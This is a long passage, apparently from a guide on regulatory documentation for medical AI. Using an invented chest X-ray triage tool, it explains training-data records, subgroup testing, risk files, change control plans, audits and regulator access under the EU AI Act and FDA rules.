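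The researchers scored the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with drains and 0.77 in those without.

The problem also appeared in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where the single label "abnormal" covered both metal implants, which are easy to see, and degenerative joint disease, which can be subtle. The model reached 0.98 on images with implants but only 0.76 on images with joint disease.

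The authors described three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, reviewers can look for patterns in the model's errors, or an algorithm can sort similar images into clusters for someone to inspect. Listing subgroups in advance is the most dependable method for groups the experts think of, but it can't find the others. The other two methods can find groups nobody expected, but only once there is a model to examine.

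Later work suggests the problem has persisted. The 2026 chest X-ray studies described earlier still dealt with drains, one of them in a newer kind of model. Kulkarni and Visweswaran report that models can detect race, sex and age from heart tracings alone, which raises the concern that they use these traits as shortcuts in place of signs of disease. Deleting the race column from the data would not prevent that, and would make it harder to notice.

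Developers can keep dividing the data into smaller subgroups indefinitely, so they have to decide how far to go. A sensible order is to start with anything doctors do in response to the disease, because treatment leaves marks that a model can learn, and then to consider differences in severity, followed by differences in equipment. The record should list the subgroups the team considered, including those it decided not to label, so that a reviewer with different clinical experience can spot what is missing.

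### Datasheets and the STANDING Together recommendations

Developers can use the format that Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. The idea comes from electronics, where each component has a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended use. Their datasheet is a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. Annex IV also calls for "datasheets" on the training data, but it does not require this template.

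The international project STANDING Together consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries and wrote 29 recommendations for health data, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published the recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025).

Datasheets and STANDING Together overlap a good deal on the data's origin, content and known errors. They differ mainly in what they cover about the people in the data. A datasheet records whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and how they are distributed. STANDING Together also covers how each person was assigned to a group, which groups are missing and why, and which are at risk of harm. If a hospital clerk guessed patients' ethnicity, for example, results by ethnic group are much less informative than they appear.

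The second part of STANDING Together, which has no real equivalent in a datasheet, recommends that anyone building a tool with the data identify the groups that matter for that use, compare performance between them and report the limitations. This suits medical AI, where the company that trains the model often had no part in creating the dataset. A developer could reasonably use the datasheet's questions for the general description and STANDING Together for everything about patients. Bakumenko and colleagues also recommend datasheets but say healthcare needs additional entries on the intended patients, the care setting and known limitations.

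Neither template has a field for chest drains, and a general template could hardly have one. Completing every field therefore does not prove that the developer has described the data well enough.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a broader format. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlined a format for documenting both datasets and models, and NIST has since released an initial public draft. NIST plans to submit the final version to private standards bodies as a proposal for a voluntary standard, which will not oblige anybody to keep these records.

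### A bad entry and a good one

Here is how the developer of the invented X-ray tool might describe its training data badly:

> We trained the model on a diverse dataset of 24,000 high-quality chest X-rays from several leading hospitals. Expert radiologists labeled the images, and we checked the data for bias.

Every word of this could be defended, and an overseer could do almost nothing with it. A better entry for the same data, again with invented figures, would look like this:

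| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Training set 2.1, closed on 14 March 2025, for model 1.3. Author: data lead. Reviewer: consultant radiologist |
| Purpose | To train a model that flags untreated collapsed lung in adult hospital patients |
| Sources | Hospital A 12,000 X-rays, B 8,000, C 4,000. Routine care, January 2018 to December 2023. All images from C come from mobile machines |
| Selection | Frontal images, patients aged 18 or over. The team dropped 1,150 images that had no readable report; 700 of them came from C's emergency department |
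| Labels | Software searched radiologists' reports for collapsed lung. Two radiologists re-read 600 images and rejected the label on 30 (5%) |
| Subgroups | Of 1,440 positive images, 960 show a chest drain and 480 do not. About 450 of the 22,560 negative images show one, judging from a sample of 2,000 |
| Gaps | No children. Only 35 untreated cases from C. No record of ethnicity for 39% of patients |
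| Known bias | The model may learn to recognise drains. Test results must be separate for images with and without them |
| Rejected alternative | Using only the first X-ray of each admission. This would have removed most drains but left about 500 positive images. Reconsider when a fourth hospital joins |

The good entry shows that two-thirds of the positive images are of patients who were already being treated, which is a weakness. The developer's staff can use the entry to address this by collecting more untreated cases, looking separately at Hospital C, and going back to the rejected alternative when they have more data.

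Such an entry need not take long to produce. At ten seconds an image, one trained person could mark the drains on all 1,440 positive X-rays in four hours, and on the sample of 2,000 negative ones in under six. Marking every image would take about 67 hours, so the example uses a sample. It is harder to involve a clinician early enough to point out that drains matter.

Article 10 would probably not require such an entry from a hospital that builds the tool only for its own use, because the joint guidance, as OpenRegulatory summarises it, also places in-house devices outside Article 6(1).

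### When the core is another company's model

All of this assumes that the developer chose the data. Suppose instead that it rebuilds the X-ray tool on a general-purpose model, which another company trained on huge amounts of text and images. The developer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on its own 24,000 X-rays. It can document those X-rays as fully as before, but it depends on the supplier for information about the rest of the training data.

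Article 53 of the AI Act requires the supplier to give such developers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, and the type, provenance and curation of its data. Annex XI describes a fuller file, which the supplier must show to the authorities on request.

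The difference is easiest to see in the *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the EU's voluntary code of practice for these suppliers. It has a box for each recipient. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, says that the information should let developers comply with their duties under the Act, but several boxes that matter for Article 10 are empty in the developer's column:

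| Information about the supplier's model | Goes to the developer | Goes to authorities on request |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data, such as text or images | Yes | Yes |
| Broad categories of source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |
| How the supplier cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| How it obtained, selected and annotated the data | No | Yes |
| Amount of data | No | Yes |
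| Subject areas, regions and languages | No | Yes |
| Measures to find unsuitable sources and biases | No | Yes |
| Reasons for key design choices | No | Yes |

A regulator could therefore learn more about the model at the core of a medical device than the device's manufacturer can. The model's supplier must publish a summary of the training content, and it may volunteer more than the form requires. But it need not tell the X-ray company whether the model was trained on any chest X-rays or how many of them showed drains.

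Article 25(4) of the Act provides another route by requiring the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies the article covers. In principle, such an agreement could fill every gap in the table, but Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act does not specify what the agreement must contain.

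Under Schnurr's proposal, a supplier that trained a model might describe the general content of its data, its quality checks and its attempts to correct bias, plus any records it has on the composition of the datasets, known gaps and the results of bias tests. It would do this separately for the training, validation and test data. This is close to what Article 10 requires of the developer and well beyond the minimum in Annex XII.

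Schnurr would also limit the duty to answer to suppliers that have a direct contract with the developer concerning the high-risk system. He thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but not to rely on such a clause if they marketed the model for those uses or knowingly accepted them. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views.

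Schnurr's practical argument for the limit is strong. The X-ray company might use a cloud service to buy access to a product built on a third company's model, and it may not know who all the suppliers are. It would struggle to get a separate agreement with each one. Schnurr prefers a chain in which each company gets information from its own supplier and passes it on. But Article 25(4) says little about suppliers further up the chain, so one uncooperative company could leave everyone below it without the information they need.

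Trade secrets are another obstacle. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it and keep the details confidential. He concedes that Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for either arrangement. The X-ray company would also learn only that the material had passed the check, which would not help its engineers find a fault.

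Freely downloadable models do not necessarily solve the problem. Article 53 exempts many of their suppliers from the documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25(4) does cover open general-purpose models, but a start-up may download one without ever dealing with the company that published it. On Schnurr's reading, no duty to cooperate would then arise. The start-up can inspect the model's parameters and still not know which patients' data was used to train it.

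A hospital that gives a general AI system a medical purpose that makes it high-risk becomes the provider under Article 25, with all the developer's duties. The original company must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The hospital should therefore read the terms before it starts.

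Annex IV requires the developer to record how it used, integrated or modified the bought-in model, whatever the supplier discloses. A good entry would give the exact version, attach the supplier's documents with their dates, and list the questions that the supplier declined to answer. The developer should ask whether the supplier trained its model on the images that the developer uses for testing. This is possible with public X-ray collections, and a form that gives the data source as "web crawling" does not show whether it happened. If the supplier cannot say, the developer should test on images that have never been online.

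## Recording tests, risks and changes

Once a model exists, the developer needs a second set of records covering how it tested the tool, which risks it found and accepted, and what it changed afterwards. The dates matter almost as much as the content, because passing a test is evidence that the tool is good enough if the team set the pass mark beforehand, but a pass mark chosen afterwards may only describe the result.

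### Fixing the test plan first

Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act. A metric is the quantity the developer measures, such as sensitivity, and the threshold is the value it has to reach. The Act lets the developer choose both, so only a dated plan can show that the developer chose them before seeing the results.

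A usable plan for the invented X-ray tool would specify the model version, the test images, the method for establishing the right answer for each image, the metrics, the pass marks and what happens if the tool fails. It would also list the subgroups that need separate results. The data record already suggests separate results for images with and without a chest drain, and for images from portable machines, which staff wheel to the bedside.

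The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) adds two useful rules for later updates, and both suit a first version equally well. The developer should keep the test data away from the people who train and tune the model. If an update fails its test, the developer should record the failure and not release the update. The team may test again if the failure turns out to have nothing to do with the plan, perhaps because image files were corrupted. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, so the record should list every failed run and the reason for repeating it.

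### Results by subgroup

The tool's overall sensitivity of 80% came from 60 X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Suppose that 12 of those came from portable machines:

| X-rays | Collapsed lungs | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Fixed machines | 48 | 39 | 81% | 68% to 90% |
| Portable machines | 12 | 9 | 75% | 47% to 91% |

These are Wilson intervals. For a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

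[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the portable X-rays this gives 0.69 ± 0.22. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give a range from just over 50% to almost 100%, and the upper limit is hard to believe for a tool that missed three of twelve patients.

A record that gives the 75% but omits the 12 makes the figure look much more precise than it is. A reader who sees 75% next to 80% will probably conclude that the tool is slightly worse on portable X-rays. That conclusion would be fair with 1,200 cases, since the interval would be about 72% to 77%. With 12 cases, a single patient moves the figure by eight percentage points, and the result is compatible both with a tool that misses half of these patients and with one that does better on portable X-rays than on the rest.

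Suppose eight of the 12 patients have chest drains and the tool caught all eight. It then caught only one of the four untreated patients, and the confidence interval for that group runs from about 5% to 70%. The tool is intended for untreated patients, so its performance for them should be recorded as still unknown.

Collecting more cases is slow. Hospital C's 4,000 portable X-rays included 35 untreated collapsed lungs, so at that rate the developer would have to review more than 11,000 to find 100. It cannot do this for every subgroup, and if it examines enough of them, a few will show poor results by chance. The team should therefore state in the plan, in advance, which subgroups have to pass and which it will only describe.

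### One hazard from start to finish

The risk file links each possible harm to what the developer did about it. Most device makers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires them to list what could go wrong, estimate how severe and likely the harm is, reduce the risk, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revisit these steps after the device is sold. AAMI CR 34971, a separate 2022 guidance document, explains how to apply the standard to AI.

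Article 9 of the AI Act follows similar steps but also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Developers must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. For the risks that remain, they must add safeguards and then give users information. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for retraining when retraining could fix the fault.

Here is how the invented developer might record a missed collapsed lung on a portable X-ray:

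| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool does not flag a collapsed lung on a portable X-ray |
| Route to harm | Flagged images go ahead of this one in the queue, and the radiologist may read it less carefully because it has no flag. The patient gets worse in the meantime |
| First estimate | Severity: death is possible. Likelihood: version 1.3 missed 3 of 12, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 53% |
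| Design measure | Version 1.4: retrain with more portable X-rays and lower the flagging threshold for them |
| Safeguard | An unflagged portable X-ray moves to the front of the queue after 60 minutes |
| Information | The instructions for use give the result for portable X-rays and the number of cases |
| Test | 100 untreated collapsed lungs on portable X-rays from a fourth hospital. To pass, the lower end of the interval must be at least 70%, which takes 79 catches |
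| Result | 84 caught (84%, interval 76% to 90%). False alarms on portable X-rays rose from 10% to 15% |
| Residual risk | About 16 in 100 remain unflagged. The clinical safety lead accepted this on 9 September 2025 because a radiologist still reads every image. Review after six months of use |

A tool that moves some patients up the queue moves others down, so a patient whose collapsed lung it misses may wait longer than if the hospital had no tool. The second row records this risk, which is the reason for the 60-minute rule.

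The new threshold also causes 50 more false alarms per 1,000 portable X-rays without a collapsed lung, and radiologists who see too many may start to ignore the flags. ISO 14971 requires developers to check whether a risk measure like this one creates new risks, so the risk of ignored flags needs its own entry.

Neither the standard nor the Act sets a limit on missed patients. Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the developer makes that judgment first. A notified body might reject the safety lead's reasoning, but it would have a specific argument and a number to assess.

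### The quality system and the version history

Someone has to be responsible for the risk file. A quality management system is the set of written procedures that specify who may approve a design, who signs off a remaining risk, and what staff do when a complaint arrives. ISO 13485 is the standard for such systems in medical device companies, and the FDA's own quality rule has been aligned with it since 2 February 2026 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

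Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system for high-risk AI and lists 13 things that system must cover. Many of them, such as design control and incident reporting, will be familiar to a company that follows ISO 13485. The detailed procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data are more likely to be new. A developer can add all of these requirements to its existing quality management system.

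IEC 62304 sets out how a company should plan, specify, test, release and maintain medical software, and it requires more documentation where a failure could cause more serious injury. Developers have to identify each version and record every change. But the standard dates from 2006 and has no rules on training data or retraining, so a developer can follow it fully and still have an incomplete record of how its model was trained and retrained.

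For an AI tool, the version entry has to include the code, the training set, the model's parameters, any bought-in components and the flagging threshold. The threshold is easy to forget because changing it doesn't alter the model, but two hospitals running the same model at different thresholds will miss different patients.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each dataset a unique identifier and each training run an ID, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model. With these records, someone investigating a case the model missed could trace version 1.4 back to the images it was trained on.

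### Event logs and how long to keep them

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, this duty starts on the same dates as the other duties for high-risk systems.

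The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so medical developers have to decide what to log. For each image, the X-ray tool could log the time, software version, machine type, score, threshold and whether it raised a flag. If it also recorded what the radiologist concluded, the developer could count missed cases. Without the machine type, nobody could use the log to check the portable X-ray hazard.

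Retention periods vary widely:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality system documents and notified body decisions (AI Act, Article 18) | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Device documentation (MDR, Article 10) | 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants |
| Logs under the developer's control (AI Act, Article 19) | Six months, or longer if the intended purpose calls for it |
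| US device records | The device's expected life, and at least two years from release |

Six months is a short time to keep logs for a medical device. If a patient complains a year after a missed diagnosis, the developer may still have the risk file but no log of which version analysed the image or what score it gave. Under Article 19, the retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a good reason to keep logs longer, although data protection law limits how long a company can hold information about identifiable patients. Some logs may also be stored on the hospital's servers, outside the developer's control.

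Article 18 covers documents but does not mention the model or the test images. A developer could keep every report for ten years and still be unable to rerun a test because it had deleted the model version it had tested. Developers should keep a working copy of each released version and, where the law allows, the images they used for testing.

### Writing down future changes in advance

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. This rule suits a pacemaker better than a model that its developer wants to retrain every year. The developer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, describing future updates and their tests. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those updates without another submission.

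The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The first describes each modification. The second sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks, and how the developer will release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

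Suppose version 1.4 of the X-ray tool goes on sale with a plan to retrain it on new portable X-rays. The plan requires the old and new versions to read the same 100 X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, which the developer has kept out of training. The new version must catch more of them than the old one, by a larger margin than chance would explain, without losing more than two percentage points of specificity.

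Version 1.4 catches 82 cases and version 1.5 catches 90. The new version finds nine cases that the old one missed and misses one that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Specificity falls by one point, so the update passes. The developer files the results, updates the instructions, tells its customers and releases version 1.5.

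The FDA also wants developers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity relative to the previous version, five updates could lower the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 70% without any of them failing the comparison.

The 2024 text gives an example, close to the invented tool, of a change that a plan would not permit. A developer sells software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, with a plan that lets the developer improve sensitivity and add new X-ray machines. The developer then uses the same images to train the model to also detect collapsed lung. The new function is just as accurate as the old one, but the developer still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function. Brown and Szewczyk list X-ray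 triage among the examples in the August 2025 version too.

The FDA reviewed tests designed for feeding tubes. It has not considered how the developer would confirm a collapsed lung, or what happens to the patient if the software misses one.

A change listed in the plan can also need a new submission if the developer doesn't follow the plan's methods. In another of the FDA's examples, a developer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method to establish the right answers. Departing from an authorised plan can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", which are legal terms for products that companies may not sell.

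These plans make the internal record more important, because the developer runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. If the developer later applies to change something else, the FDA expects a summary of the earlier updates but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Until an inspector visits, the developer's own files may be the only evidence that version 1.5 should have been released.

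The AI Act has a similar arrangement. According to OpenRegulatory, planned changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the original technical documentation specified them and the first assessment covered them. Developers must also judge each change under medical device law, which uses a different test, so an update can be acceptable under the AI Act and still need approval under the MDR.

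### Internal audit

An internal audit is a check by employees who did not build the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a procedure for auditing AI before launch, drawing on aviation, finance and medical devices. All but one of the authors worked at Google. The procedure has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
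2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part, interview those people and read the records of earlier versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways the product could fail, and rank the risks for testing.
3. **Artifact collection.** They use a checklist to find out which documents exist, including datasheets and model cards.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, starting with the highest risks, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
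5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on a plan for repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report. The company may also delay or cancel the product.

For the X-ray tool, mapping would put missed cases on portable X-rays near the top of the list. In the testing stage, the auditors would collect untreated cases from portable machines and look at which ones the tool missed. They could do this more easily than an outsider because they have access to the training data and earlier models.

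The paper illustrates the audit procedure with two invented projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening reports of child abuse, so it does not test whether audits make products safer. It acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests and warns that audits can become "acts of reputation management". It leaves open how large a difference in performance between groups a company should tolerate.

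Little public evidence shows whether AI companies carry out such audits or whether managers act on them, and companies rarely publish the reports. Medical device companies are under more pressure to at least do the audits, because ISO 13485 requires them at planned intervals and notified bodies check that they are done.

Whether the company heeds the findings is harder to establish, but how it closed them is one indication. If nearly every finding led to a revised document and none to a revised product, the company is probably not heeding its auditors. US rules generally kept internal audit reports out of routine FDA inspections until February 2026, when the new quality rule ended that exemption. Inspectors can now check what the company did about a finding, though auditors may write less frankly as a result.

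### Signs of a bad record

Even people who know little about the model can see some faults in a record, such as a file that the team wrote after the fact. Its documents may all date from the weeks before an assessment, or the risk file may never have changed while the model went through six versions. Late documents are not always dishonest. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write missing documentation themselves or require the team to write it. But late documents should carry their real dates and say which parts their writers reconstructed from memory.

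Reusing test images for tuning is harder to spot. Suppose a team builds ten versions that each truly catch 75% of collapsed lungs, tests them all on the same 60 cases and reports the best result. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 83% on average through luck alone. Real versions tend to miss many of the same images, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the reported figure would still be too high. Logging every use of the test set would make such reuse visible. The invented developer needed new images for version 1.4 because it had already used the old results to decide on a lower threshold.

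A third fault is a result that nobody can match to a model version. The instructions might give a sensitivity of 84% when the test report lists no model, or lists version 1.4 when hospitals are running 1.5. An assessor can check for this by picking one published number and asking the developer to retrieve the test images, model and threshold behind it and rerun the test. A company with good records should be able to do that in a day or two.

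### The complaint about paperwork

Developers complain, with some justification, that recording tests, risks and changes takes time away from improving the product. The European Parliament and Council conceded that complying with the AI Act had turned out to be more burdensome than expected. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is the opposite of how most AI teams work. They also warn that yes-or-no checklists can turn into box-ticking.

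The law requires the quality system to be proportionate to the size of the company, and Article 63 lets small firms without partner or linked companies meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way. These firms still have to meet the other duties in full.

The complaint about paperwork is strongest where two laws require the same information in different forms, or where nobody will read the document. It is much weaker for the entries that matter most here. Writing "9 of 12" instead of "75%" takes no extra effort, and software can attach a version number to every test result automatically. In the portable X-ray example, finding 100 untreated patients took the most effort. They were needed to find out whether the tool works, and a shorter form would not have made them easier to find.

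## Giving regulators and assessors access

The first outsiders to read a developer's internal record usually do so in confidence. A notified body or an FDA reviewer can see failed tests, rejected designs and patient images that the company would never publish. But hardly anyone else can tell how carefully the assessor read the file, or whether the file supports the decision.

### What a company submits to a notified body

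Medical device law determines the procedure for assessing AI in medical devices. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body must also check during the MDR assessment that the AI meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data, logging and human oversight. It must check the quality management system against Article 17.

Article 43(3) also applies parts of Annex VII, an assessment procedure that lawmakers wrote mainly for biometric systems. The European Commission's *Annex VII* reproduces the procedure in full. The Omnibus, or European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added two parts to the list for medical devices:

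| Part of Annex VII | What it provides | Applied to devices |
|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | An application with the quality system documents and the technical documentation for every AI system under that quality system | Since the Omnibus |
| Point 4.3 | Access to training, validation and test data | In the original Act |
| Point 4.4 | Further evidence and tests, including the notified body's own | In the original Act |
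| Point 4.5 | Access to the model, as a last resort | In the original Act |
| Point 4.6, fifth paragraph | Retraining if the training data do not meet the requirements | In the original Act |
| Point 5 | Visits to the developer's premises and periodic audits | Since the Omnibus |

OpenRegulatory's copy of MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance from June 2025, contains only the older list. A company that prepares from the guidance alone could miss the additions.

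The company must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several and choose the most lenient. The MDR also requires the company to disclose earlier refusals. If it gives misleading answers to a notified body's questions, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single file for the Act and device law, and MDCG 2025-6 also advises this. For the invented X-ray tool, the missed collapsed lung on a portable X-ray appears once in the risk file, and the developer refers to that entry under both laws. Two separate files would soon differ, for example, if an engineer updated the sensitivity for version 1.5 in only one of them.

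The guidance comes from two groups of national representatives and is not binding. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish its own guidelines on fitting the Act's risk and quality rules into existing device procedures.

The simplified form is open to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, and "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits. Around 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, so the simplified form could become the usual one.

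The notified body must accept the form but can reject the evidence on it. A developer that writes "9 of 12" in a short box gives the assessor as much information as a full page on the result would. If the box contains only "75%", the assessor can demand the missing details under point 4.4, and the company will have saved little work. Companies that want the simplified route must use the Commission's form, for which the Omnibus sets no deadline.

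### Which files the assessor reads

A notified body examines the documentation for every Class III device, but only a sample for most devices in Classes IIa and IIb. Before it issues a certificate, it must assess at least one representative device from each category in Class IIa and from each "generic device group" in Class IIb. MDCG 2025-6 confirms that these rules also apply to high-risk AI. The notified body examines further samples while the certificate is in force.

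The uncertain class of the X-ray tool therefore matters a good deal. Suppose its developer sells five tools that flag findings on X-rays, all in Class IIb and the same group, and the notified body chooses the one for broken wrists. The collapsed-lung tool could then go on sale before any assessor had read about the chest drains in its training data. Under the amended Article 43(3), the notified body would probably have the collapsed-lung tool's file, since the application must contain one for each AI system, but it would have no duty to read it at that stage.

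Sampling is harder to defend for AI tools than for a catheter that comes in twelve lengths, where a fault in one length is likely to affect the others. Five AI tools can share the same code, engineers and written procedures but be trained on entirely different images, so a sound dataset for wrists is little evidence of a sound dataset for lungs. Notified bodies could reduce this weakness by treating tools with different training data as separate when they choose the sample.

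### From a question to the model itself

Once an assessor has read the file, questions go back to the company. These exchanges are confidential, so the following examples are invented, but they use entries from the X-ray tool's record:

| Entry in the file | Question from the assessor | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The team dropped 1,150 images without a readable report, 700 of them from Hospital C's emergency department | Were these patients more seriously ill than the rest? | A radiologist reads a random sample of the dropped images |
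| Version 1.4 caught 84 of 100 untreated collapsed lungs on portable X-rays | Had anyone used these images to choose the threshold? | The log of every use of the test set |
| False alarms on portable X-rays rose from 10% to 15% | Will radiologists start to ignore the flags? | A study of radiologists using the tool |
| The safety lead accepted 16 missed cases in 100 | How long do those patients wait, compared with a hospital that has no tool? | Reading times with and without the tool |

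If the answers are not good enough, the assessor can ask for the training, validation and test data. Point 4.3 gives the notified body full access to these data where this is relevant and necessary for its work. The company may provide access remotely so that it doesn't have to send copies of 24,000 X-rays to another organisation.

The wording covers only the data the developer "used", which leaves out the images it dropped. For the 700 images from the emergency department, the assessor would have to rely on point 4.4, which lets it require further evidence or tests. If the assessor is still dissatisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. For example, it could run the tool on untreated cases from another hospital.

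The notified body can request access to the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request. It can then obtain the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. A suspicion that the tool recognises drains would probably not justify access at first, because the notified body could largely check this by testing the tool on images without drains. The parameters would become more relevant if the results changed from one test to the next and the company could not explain why.

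If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body has to explain what was wrong with the data. This explanation makes a refusal more useful to the engineers, although they may need many months to collect better images.

The legal text leaves two questions open that could cause disputes. The first is whether Point 5 lets auditors run additional tests on medical devices during periodic audits. It allows these tests only on systems with a certificate issued under Annex VII, but medical devices receive theirs under the MDR. The second is whether notified bodies can access the data on ethnicity and similar traits that a developer processes to check for bias. Article 4a bars "other parties" from these data, and the Act does not specify whether that includes notified bodies.

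Before it runs a bias check, the developer should therefore agree with the notified body on what evidence will be enough after it has deleted the data. It also needs to check its contracts with hospitals, because a contract that lets it train on the images but forbids it to show them to anyone else would make it hard to grant the assessor access.

### What authorities can obtain after sale

A notified body works for a fee and mostly deals with the company before the product is sold. A market surveillance authority is a public body that can investigate products already in use. For medical devices, the market surveillance authority is normally the national authority that enforces device law, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*, though a member state may choose another.

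Article 21 requires the developer to respond to a reasoned request with all the information needed to demonstrate that the system complies. It also has to give access to the automatic logs under its control. Article 74 adds access to the datasets and, in some cases, the source code:

| Material | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | In the application | Full access where relevant and necessary |
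| Training, validation and test data | Full access where relevant and necessary | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| Model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed | Not mentioned in Article 74 |
| Source code | Not mentioned in Annex VII | On a reasoned request, if necessary and if tests based on the company's data and documents have proved insufficient |

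The difference between the last two rows matters because a neural network's source code may reveal little about its behaviour. The code describes the network's structure and how the team trained it, while the parameters contain what the network learned from the images. An authority with only the code could spot a programming error but would struggle to find out whether the X-ray tool relies on chest drains.

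The EU's general regulation on market surveillance also allows the authority to obtain product samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows it to do this remotely. An inspector could therefore pose as a hospital, subscribe to the tool and feed it X-rays chosen by the authority's own radiologists. Unlike a request for documents, this test would not warn the company or depend on the quality of its records.

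A developer that builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model may not have the information the authority needs. If an authority has made every appropriate effort and still cannot finish its investigation, Article 75(3) (as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows it to ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. The developer has no equivalent right, so it could face questions from an authority that knows more about the underlying model than it does.

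The Omnibus also changed how bodies that protect fundamental rights get access. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation it needs for its work, and the authority must request the material from the developer where necessary. If Black patients complained that a tool missed their illness more often, the equality body could ask for the results by ethnic group. But it could not obtain those results if nobody had compared the groups, and the X-ray tool's data record has no ethnicity for 39% of patients.

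Some of these rules may still change for devices. The Commission can limit duties in Articles 17 to 25 where device law already covers them, and these articles include the duty in Article 21 to answer an authority's requests. This power does not cover Article 74, so authorities would keep their access to documents and datasets even if the Commission limited Article 21.

### How the law protects trade secrets

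A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's labelling method or model design could qualify. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else who applies the Act to keep such information confidential, and it explicitly includes source code.

Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their task. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it when it is no longer needed. These duties are reasonable, since a regulator's server holding patient images and models from dozens of companies would be an attractive target.

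These protections do not give a company a general right to refuse access. Article 78 restricts what the authority may do with a trade secret after receiving it, so a company cannot refuse a request for training data solely because the data is confidential. A company has a stronger argument when an assessor requests the model, because the assessor has to show that less intrusive checks have failed.

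Confidentiality also has limits. Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and it recognises exceptions in EU trade secrets law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. That exception could protect an employee who exposed a falsified test, though it would be less certain to protect someone who disclosed a lawful but disappointing result.

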